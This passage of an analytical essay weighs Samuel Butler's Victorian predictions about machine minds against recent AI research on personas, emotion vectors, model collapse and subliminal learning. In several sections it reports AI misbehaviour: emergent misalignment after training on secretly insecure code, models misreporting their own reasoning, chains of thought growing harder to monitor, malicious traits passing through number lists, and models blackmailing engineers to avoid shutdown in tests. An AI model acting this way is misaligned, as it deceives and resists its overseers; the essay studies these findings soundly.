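The physical work has not changed in the same way, and its shortages resemble the ten missing parts. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that two of the main makers of high-speed memory had sold all their output for the year. Large electrical transformers took three to five years to arrive, and a connection to the electricity grid took three to seven. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated that 30 to 50 per cent of the large data centres due to open in 2026 would open late or not at all. If building grew by 77 per cent a year, a company ordering transformers three years ahead would have to order for an industry more than five times its present size. Improvements to a model's code do not make transformers arrive sooner unless the model can also help run the factory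 that makes them.

The money is limited too. Clover uses sunlight to make the nectar that it gives bees, but AI data centres don't yet clearly earn enough to pay for their own construction. The four companies earn much of their money from advertising, online shopping and older kinds of computing, and they spend part of it on AI in the hope of a return. Unlike bees, they can stop building if the return disappoints. The existing processors would then wear out or become obsolete over several years without replacing themselves. Joseph Kelleam imagined something similar in *Rust* (1939), which Taylor and Dorin describe. In the story, robots outlive humanity, try to build more of their kind, and fail before they corrode.

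Butler's strong prediction of 1863 has therefore not come true, though it can't be refuted because it gave no date. His weaker claim of 1872 is true, but it was already true of steam engines when he made it, so it counts for little as a forecast. It is more useful as a way to measure how much machines still depend on people. One could count the hours of human work that go into each new data centre, from the mine to the final inspection, and see whether the number falls from year to year. If the hours fell close to zero for software alone, people would still control how many machines there were. They would also have to fall for chips, transformers and power stations before machines could reproduce without people.

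## Whether machine minds are foreign or human-like

Butler expected machines to develop minds, but his descriptions of those minds are hard to reconcile. In the 1863 letter, he wrote that machines would have "no evil passions, no jealousy, no avarice" and no regrets, and that people would look up to them for their self-control. The fictional scholar in *The Book of the Machines*, part of *Erewhon*, which Butler published nine years later, is less admiring. He expects a new phase of mind, as different from every known kind as an animal's is from a plant's, and so foreign that people can't use their experience to imagine it. He also doubts that people could ever safely rely on a machine's conscience.

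The scholar argues from the history of the earth that it is rash to treat animal minds as the last kind. Anyone who had seen the planet when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have wrongly declared that nothing conscious could come of it. His argument shows that a new kind of mind is possible, but gives no reason to expect one in machines. He also asks whether a steam engine might already have a kind of consciousness, and nobody has settled that question for today's machines either. Researchers can make more progress on how machines behave, how they represent the world internally and what they aim at.

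The forecast about speech, from the same chapter, starts with the steam whistle. When one locomotive whistles, another gets out of its way, but only because a driver hears the whistle. The scholar wonders whether machines will one day hear for themselves, and whether their language will develop from animal-like cries into speech as intricate as ours.

This prediction has come true. Language models read and write about almost any subject, some of them listen and talk, and AI agents exchange messages with no person in between. *Erewhon* appeared four years before Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, so a well-read engineer would have thought the idea unlikely. Butler deserves a good deal of credit, though he phrased it as a question and gave no date.

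He was wrong about how machines would acquire language. Developers trained them on human language, whereas he expected them to build one from their own signals. This makes his prediction of a foreign mind less likely to be right, because a machine that learns language by predicting what people write may also learn a lot about people.

### The space of possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, made the best-known modern case for expecting machine minds to be foreign in a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that people understand each other by using their own brains as a model of someone else's, which works because all human brains have the same complicated machinery. Evolution can't easily give some members of a species a complex organ that the others lack. If an organ needed ten genes, each present in a tenth of the population,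 only one person in ten billion would have all ten.

An AI need not share the mental machinery that humans have in common. Yudkowsky pictured a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny circle in one corner, and warned that our intuitions work only inside that circle. As an example, he used old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed, probably without noticing, that a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

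In an essay the same year, he argued that if a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions, so any claim about all minds has that many chances to be false.

This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent machine must be like us. It doesn't settle what a particular machine will be like, because that depends on how people make it. The same counting argument applies to text. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1431 possible strings of a thousand characters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries roughly one bit per character, which would make only about 10^301 of those strings plausible English. A model trained on English still writes English, even though almost all possible strings are gibberish. Yudkowsky never claimed that developers would pick minds at random,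 and in 2008 few people expected them to start by training a machine to imitate human writing.

### Why human text produces human patterns

Pretraining penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that comes next, so it rewards anything that improves the prediction, including knowledge of the writer's state of mind. Suppose half of the customers who write to a company are angry, and that angry customers threaten legal action half the time while calm ones never do. A model that can't tell the two groups apart does best by giving a threat a probability of one quarter, for an average loss of 0.81 bits per message. A model that can tell them apart has a loss of 1 bit on angry messages and zero on calm ones, for an average of 0.5 bits. Training strengthens whatever inside the network produces this lower loss.

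Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build a general account on this in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic and say the idea is not original to them. They gave a pretrained version of Claude the start of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model continued the story with David torn between friendship and ambition, then writing a lukewarm reference. To write that, it needed some representation of what each character knew and wanted.

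On this account, pretraining produces something like an author who can write many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. This would explain some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to train. For example, one Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

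Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that predicting people is a different task from being a person. He imagined a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The person who wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it from left to right would have to factorise each product, which is far harder. Pretraining therefore rewards human-like output without requiring a human-like method, so we can't tell from the theory alone how human-like a model is inside.

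### Models in psychology experiments

Behaviour is the easiest part to test, because psychologists have spent decades recording how people's thinking goes wrong. People tend to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion. Many people accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", but the argument is invalid because things that aren't flowers, such as cows, also need water. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models also make this kind of error and, like people, reason better when logic and common knowledge agree.

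Models can also exaggerate a human bias. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people on moral dilemmas. People usually judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, and the models showed this bias more strongly. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, on that text. The training added weights equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose choices were not in its training data.

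The score was the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, but with natural logarithms instead of bits, and it was averaged over the choices people made. Lower scores are better. The last column shows the score converted back to a typical probability.

| Model | Score | Typical probability given to the real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialist models from psychology | 0.56 | 57% |
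| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur's lead is the main result, but the bottom row is more informative about pretraining. Without special training on these experiments, Llama came close to models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialist models, which researchers normally fit to one person at a time. Llama's pretraining data may also have included descriptions of some of the experiments.

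Centaur also had human weaknesses. In one set of economic games, it correctly predicted the moves of people 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial agent with matched statistics only 35 per cent of the time. People in the original study were also better at predicting other people than the artificial agent.

A model can predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option 50 times, notices that it no longer gives rewards, and then chooses the right-hand option 50 times. A rule that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. But if the rule were used to make the choices, starting with the left-hand option, it would never switch, even after the rewards stopped.

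*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on a task in which the rewards switched halfway through. Some runs of Centaur never changed their choice, and others switched back and forth almost at random. The Llama model Centaur was built from predicted the choices less well but adapted more naturally. This comparison was with a simulated learner rather than with people. Centaur also made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test it had not been trained on.

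The two teams also reached different conclusions about a task in which people choose between two slot machines. People try the less familiar machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself and found that it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the difference in exploration between having six choices left and having one. Both results could be right, since two players can earn the same amount with different strategies. But the task was designed to measure that difference, so the second result matters more.

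### Whether the likeness is only on the surface

Some critics think results like Centaur's are not evidence about minds. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The paper argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism for how people think, and would probably do well on any data with regular patterns, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether similar behaviour is a sign of similar cognition. According to *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), Centaur's only task is to complete a story about somebody taking part in an experiment, and it doesn't do the experiment itself.

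They are right that prediction alone doesn't explain how people think. An experienced poker player can predict a beginner's bets without playing like a beginner. But the last objection is very close to Marks and colleagues' view that the model behind every AI assistant is completing a story about a character. The two sides mostly agree about what the model does, but disagree about whether a good enough story contains something that works like a character's beliefs and feelings.

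If the likeness were only on the surface, researchers who looked inside a model should find little besides associations between words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its network's activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. They called the resulting direction in the network's activity an emotion vector.

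To check that the vectors were not just responding to emotional words, the researchers used prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user said how much Tylenol he had taken for back pain, and activity along the vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

They then asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rate lower (−0.74). To test whether the vectors influenced the model's choices, the researchers also added them while the model read roughly half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal ratings, raising one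 by 212 points would lead the model to choose it about 77 per cent of the time, while lowering it by 303 instead would reduce its share from half to about 15 per cent.

Butler's scholar looked forward to a time when anyone could examine a single hair under a microscope and learn whether its owner "could be insulted with impunity". Emotion vectors come fairly close to this for language models, and another Anthropic paper, *Persona vectors*, does much the same for character traits.

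These results are good evidence that emotional language in Claude is more than a habit of wording, but they don't show that the model has emotions as people do. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the network's activity. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant, and the model can use earlier text to keep track of who feels what. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, calls it debatable whether this can teach us anything about emotion in brains.

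### Unspoken words

People can talk about a plan they are making, but not about how their muscles keep them upright. In a second study of the same model, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model has a similar division between a small set of contents it can report and reason with and a large amount of automatic processing.

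They measured how a small change in the network's activity, h, at one layer alters the activity at the last layer, and averaged this effect, ∂h_final/∂h_layer, over a thousand texts. From this they could work out which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce each word in its vocabulary, now or later. Averaging picks out words that the model is generally ready to produce, even if it never produces them in the text at hand.

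When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 and then 7 appeared among these unspoken words. In another test, they gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When questioned, the model said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so the swap changed what the model could report and reason about without changing its automatic use of the language.

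Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped develop the theory of the brain behind the study. They were not entirely detached reviewers, because they had discussed the work with one of its leaders while it was in progress. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) found many parallels with the brain. One was that only a small share of information enters the workspace, less than a tenth of the variation in any layer's activity. At first they thought the model's capacity of about 25 concepts was too large, since human working memory holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that the 25 concepts belonged to about six coherent ideas.

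Most of the listed differences between brains and language models are physical. In the brain, loops of neurons keep a thought going, whereas a language model passes activity through its layers in one direction and gets something like a loop only when its output is fed back in as input. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

The methods in both studies depend on existing words. Sofroniew and colleagues started from human words for emotions, so their method would miss a state that has no name in English. The lens finds only contents that correspond to words in the model's vocabulary. Marks and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the parts of a model that researchers can interpret may be the human-like parts. Nobody knows how much of the rest would look foreign if researchers could interpret it.

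### Where models depart from people

The most surprising departure came from an experiment by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained models to write programs with security holes without telling the user. The training data contained only code, but afterwards the models also gave harmful advice on other subjects, and some claimed that AI should enslave humans. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In the first version of the experiment, the retrained GPT-4o gave such answers to a set of selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

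A model trained to write insecure code can go on to favour enslaving humanity. This looks very foreign, since a programmer who gets into bad habits at work doesn't usually do the same. The persona account makes it less strange. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is more likely than other people to be malicious in general, so the training is evidence that the Assistant is malicious too. When researchers used the same code but had the user ask for insecure programs, the wider misalignment did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully well in a school play, which teaches acting.

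Other evidence supports the same view. OpenAI researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's activity that strongly controls the effect and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activity before the narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. They also found that the damage was uneven across questions. This does not fit the simplest persona account well, because a thoroughly wicked character should behave badly more consistently.

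Most of this explanation came after the fact. The researchers surveyed experts before publishing the original result, and the experts did not expect it. Knowledge of people helped explain the result but had not led anyone to predict it. The way models acquire these characters is also foreign, even if the characters are familiar. A few thousand samples of code don't replace a person's character. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models can become malicious by reading lists of numbers, which doesn't happen to people.

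Models' mistakes can be just as odd. Some that were good at advanced mathematics said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". The second error occurs because the model receives the word as one or a few tokens, not as letters, so it has to know the spelling from elsewhere. Marks and colleagues blame such errors on the model as author, not on the character it writes. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may simply not know better. This is plausible, but it makes the persona account harder to refute, because any human-like behaviour supports it and any other behaviour can be put down to the author's mistakes.

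People also can't rely on a model to explain its own reasoning. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. In another experiment that year, Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time.

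The model's method of addition is foreign, but its false account of that method is human-like. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenters secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Dehaene and Naccache note that people often invent such explanations. In a stranger case, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. People seldom reverse themselves about a sum they have just checked.

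### Training that rewards results

Post-training increasingly uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Pretraining penalises a model for departing from human writing, but a score for a correct answer doesn't depend on whether the model reached it in a human way. This kind of training can produce skill without any human examples. In 2017, the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves, and came to play both better than any person.

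Language models show signs of a similar drift. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model largely by reinforcement learning, the model mixed languages in its reasoning. The company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the results slightly worse. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety group, published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that used words such as "watchers" and "illusions" in ways an ordinary reader would not follow. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

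A model can become harder to monitor without becoming more foreign, just as a person becomes harder to monitor when they stop muttering while doing sums. The model might write less because it can do more of the work without writing, or it might use language in a way that nobody else can follow, and only the second possibility would support Butler.

Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect models to stay fairly human. Training tends to reuse what a network already has, as evolution turned the same set of bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can already simulate a capable person has an easy way to score well as an assistant. Their impression, which they did not measure, is that the persona account worked no worse in 2025, although developers greatly increased post-training that year. They expect the account to weaken if developers train models on tasks unlike anything people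 do, such as running hundreds of factories from raw sensor data.

A frontier developer could quite easily measure whether a model drifts away from human-like thinking during reinforcement learning. It could save the model at ten points in training, then test each version for human biases, measure its emotion vectors and check whether outside readers can follow its reasoning. A steady decline in all three would be evidence of drift. If only readability fell, the model's reasoning might just have become more private.

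### Behaviour, representation and motive

Butler's 1872 claim that machine minds would be foreign to ours fails if knowledge of human minds helps people understand or predict machine ones. That knowledge usually does help with behaviour. Someone who knows how people reason, plead and make excuses can guess much of what a chatbot will do, and their wrong guesses will mainly involve odd errors and the effects of training. The claim has therefore failed so far, but Butler gave no date, so it could still come true.

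Butler's 1863 prediction that machine minds would be perpetually calm has held up no better. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did. Butler expected calm because he thought machines would have no wants, but these models learned from people, who have many. A developer could train a model to sound calm, but Marks and colleagues warn that the model might learn to play a character who hides its feelings.

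The evidence on internal representation is more mixed. Claude has representations of emotions, languages and intermediate results that researchers can name in English, and changing them changes its behaviour in the expected direction. But it adds numbers by a method that children don't learn at school, and researchers can't read most of its activity with the lens. On this evidence, Butler was wrong about the parts that researchers can read, but he may still be right about the rest.

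Motive is the hardest to score because researchers disagree about what would have the motive. In one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. In another, it is an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop doing so. Marks and colleagues see some evidence against the alien actor. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it completed the text as if it were part of a computer file and showed no sign of other goals.

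Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to choose when it has the option, and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, which it avoids. When asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. In many variants of the test, the pretrained version typically gave each about half. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. Most people would share this preference, so the result is weak evidence of foreign motives, but it does suggest that post-training changes more than how the model writes the Assistant's part.

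Butler's warning about machines' moral sense has held up better than his other claims about mind. He gave no real reason for it, but it comes just after he imagines machines becoming far more capable than people. In experiments, a little training on bad code was enough to make a widely used model that had seemed good behave badly. The misaligned models mostly sounded like villains that people had already written.

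## What models inherit from human culture and from each other

Misaligned models sound like villains from human books, films and websites. Most of what models learn comes from the same sources, so they inherit mainly through text, in three ways. First, developers train models on what people have written. Second, they train models on the output of other models, by distillation or by adding synthetic data (text that a model wrote) to the training set. Third, people pick up some of what they read from models and write things that developers later use to train new models.

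### A large number of parents

A model's acquired traits can pass to its successor, whereas human genes don't carry what parents learned or built up during their lives. A blacksmith's daughter isn't born with strong arms, but if post-training makes a model better at chemistry, developers can start its successor from the improved weights or train it on the improved model's answers.

A model also has far more than two parents. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, so a novel of 100,000 tokens would be about one part in 150 million of the training data. On average, a person inherits about as small a share of their genes from an ancestor 27 generations back. But a model's millions of parents all contribute at once, and they may have lived centuries apart.

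Butler wrote that the higher machines would have "a large number of parents". He was presumably thinking of workshops, since he held that specialised machines breed each part of a steam engine. A Victorian engineer would have had little reason to disagree, so the remark earns little credit as a forecast, though it fits language models better than it fitted engines. In *Life and Habit* (1878), Butler also argued that offspring inherit their parents' habits as a kind of unconscious memory. Biologists rejected this for animals, but a language model does inherit its predecessor's habits when it trains on that model's answers.

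Having many parents can destroy variation if their traits blend. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in 1867, when most people thought that a child was a blend of its parents. If each child is the average of k unrelated parents, the variance among the children is only 1/k of the variance among the parents. With two parents the variance would halve every generation, and with ten it would fall to a tenth, so selection would soon have little to act on. Genes avoid the problem because parents pass them on whole. Pretraining seems to avoid much of it too, since a pretrained model can write like a bishop or like a pirate without averaging them. But post-training narrows the model to one main character, and a successor that learns only from that character's answers inherits much less of the variety.

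### Turing's cultural search

Alan Turing described something close to this inheritance in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. He thought intellectual activity consisted mainly of search, and he distinguished evolutionary search from cultural search. Evolutionary search is for combinations of genes that survive. In cultural search, the whole human community looks for new techniques. Each person spends about twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a few discoveries that pass to others. Turing thought a man who grew up alone would develop no intellectual power.

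Langdon, a computer scientist, lists Turing's report in a bibliography of genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection. But developers make language models by something closer to Turing's cultural search. In pretraining, a model absorbs people's techniques, and in reinforcement learning it may find a few of its own. Turing also proposed teaching machines with signals for pleasure and pain, which resembles reinforcement learning. He considered letting a machine roam the countryside to learn for itself, but preferred to start with a brain without a body and teach it things like games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

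Turing deserves more credit here than Butler, because few engineers in 1948 would have thought that a machine needed a culture. But his account of cultural search was about people, and he imagined a teacher instructing one machine, not a company training it on a library.

### Cultural technologies or agents

If a model's abilities come from human culture, thinking of it as a new species may be a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are mainly a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated, and compare them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but people don't usually think the market has a mind. In *AI as Social Technology*, two of the same researchers, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, call it a category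 error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Butler's limb theory of 1865 was an early version of this view.

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues gave machines a larger part in their 2023 account of "machine culture". Culture changes as people produce variants, pass them on and keep some of them, and in this account machines now help with all three. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives two examples, recommendation software, which changes who learns from whom, and language models, which store knowledge and pass it on.

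The main objection is that some models, unlike libraries, behave like agents. In Anthropic's tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why*. Reinforcement learning also gives machines skills they didn't learn from any culture, as it did for AlphaZero in Go.

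Defenders of the cultural view could reply that bureaucracies also resist being shut down, and that a model which blackmails someone is only repeating what was in stories. The first reply is good, because an institution can act against people's wishes without having a mind of its own. The second is weaker, because someone who learned blackmail from crime novels is still a blackmailer. According to Turing, people also get most of their intellectual power from culture, and they are still agents. Farrell and colleagues seem right about where most of a model's abilities come from, but we can't predict from that how the model will use them.

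### Copies of copies

The lecturer in Forster's story who wants ideas to be "tenth-hand" uses the French Revolution as his example. He tells his audience to learn what one thinker thought another thought about it, through a long chain that leads back to the historian Thomas Carlyle and to Mirabeau, who took part in the revolution. He looks forward to a generation that will see the revolution as it would have happened in the days of the Machine. In the story, then, copying removes detail and also pulls each copy towards what the copiers already believe.

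Researchers call the AI version of this decay model collapse, and a normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how it works. Suppose someone draws 100 samples from a bell curve and fits a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those samples most probable. They then draw 100 samples from the new curve and repeat the process. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. On average it is slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n) times the previous curve's variance. With 100 samples, it shrinks by 1 per cent a round, to about 37 per cent of its original value after 100 rounds.

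Keeping the old samples limits the total loss. If each round fits the curve to every sample so far, including the original 100, the expected loss in round k is 1/k² of a per cent. That is 1 per cent in the first round, a quarter of a per cent in the second and a ninth of a per cent in the third, and the losses never add up to more than about 1.6 per cent.

| Round | Expected variance, newest samples only | Expected variance, all samples kept |
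|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Without the old samples, rare events disappear first. In the original curve, about one sample in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the centre of the curve doesn't move, a value that high turns up about once in 2.8 million samples. For a language model, the rare events might be unusual words or little-known facts.

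After 100 rounds, a typical run has only about 13 per cent of its variance left, though a few runs with much more raise the average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk, in which each round's sampling error adds to the last, and finds that biased estimates speed up the collapse. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias and keeps the average variance level, but a typical run still falls to about 36 per cent because gains and losses multiply. For example, a loss of 10 per cent followed by a gain of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent. Larger samples help more. With 10,000 samples a round, the expected loss of variance over 100 rounds is only about 1 per cent.

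In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round of training, the models got only slightly worse.

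*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) pointed out that developers don't normally discard human text when they train a new model. In its experiments, collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated data still ends up worse than one trained only on real data, because the synthetic share keeps growing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data.

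Much of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for errors that grow without limit, and counts at least three other uses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), for example, defines total collapse as the model giving all its probability to a single token. Mixing in real data can prevent both kinds of collapse and still leave a model somewhat worse than it would have been without the synthetic text.

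Developers also rarely train on raw output. They might have a model write ten programs and keep only those that pass a test, which adds information the model didn't have. Forster's people lost this kind of outside check when they stopped visiting the surface, and could then compare a lecture only with other lectures. History and personal advice have no test that is as easy to run, so the decay Forster described in the lectures is more likely there. Forster was right about what happens when copies are made only from other copies, but developers have mostly avoided that so far.

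### Traits that pass through numbers

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the text, which Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiments, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says owls. The instruction didn't change the teacher's weights, but training changes the student's, so the student keeps the preference without being given the instruction.

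A shared starting point explains much of this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small change that makes the student produce the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other habits. Training a network with different starting weights on the same numbers changes it in other ways. Similarly, a message written as page and line numbers works only if both people have the same edition of the book.

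Most tests on unrelated models fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether a preference for cats would pass from OLMo, an open model, to Alibaba's model Qwen. After training, Qwen named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, down from 2.0 per cent before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a skill can pass between copies of one model. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated questions. A Qwen student trained on those answers also got better at counting letters, though it remained far worse than the teacher. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent, almost the same as the 9.3 per cent scored by a student whose teacher lacked the skill.

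A trait can also pass between models with different starting points, but usually in a much weaker form. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models, mostly of 160 million weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of the students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the control group. Among those successes, the median rise in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent succeeded and the median rise was 0.8 points.

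Researchers also disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights. It also depended on context. One student answered "wolf" about 50 per cent of the time when given the same opening instructions as in training, and about 13 per cent of the time without them, close to the 9 per cent before training.

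Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, adjusting the size of the training steps for each method. With about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, a fully trained student named cats 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible add-on did so 87 per cent of the time. Full training could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data. They suggest that a student with little room to change learns a simple explanation of the numbers, and that the simplest may be that their source favours cats.

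This channel is therefore most worrying for a developer that distils its own models, because they share a lineage. Filtering the text for signs of a bad trait may not stop the trait from being passed on. The experiments mostly tested whether models pass on a favourite animal, though Cloud and colleagues also passed on malicious behaviour. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this happens when they train real products.

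### From models back to people

AI phrasing is already easy to find in written English. In a 2025 study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues found that some stylistic words, such as "delves", suddenly became much more common after ChatGPT appeared. From the size of the increase, they estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts.

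Many scientists had pasted in a model's sentences, so this doesn't show that they have changed how they write. Speech is better evidence. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, including Brinkmann, analysed transcripts of about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from a script that a model had written, but that is less likely in a casual podcast. Fashions in words also change without machines, and *Technohybridism* (2026) argues that researchers need a way to separate those changes from the ones machines cause.

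People can learn strategies from machines as well as vocabulary. Minkyu Shin and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players made better and more original decisions after programs began to beat them. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) reports an experiment in which people passed a machine's strategy on to others, who understood it and kept using it. This can happen when the strategy is hard for people to find alone, easy enough to learn and clearly better than what they did before. Most of the words that models use unusually often aren't clearly better than the alternatives, so people may drop them sooner than they would a good Go opening.

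The loop closes when developers train new models on what these people write and say. Some evidence supports each part of the loop, but nobody seems to have followed a single phrase or idea from a model into human use and then into a later model. Researchers could do this with an invented word, if a developer agreed to have a popular chatbot use it.

### Stories about dangerous AI

Models inherit many stories about AI. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites an investigation by *The Atlantic* that found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. In May 2026, Anthropic blamed its model's blackmail in tests mainly on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic is not a neutral judge, since this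 explanation puts much of the blame on other people's writing.

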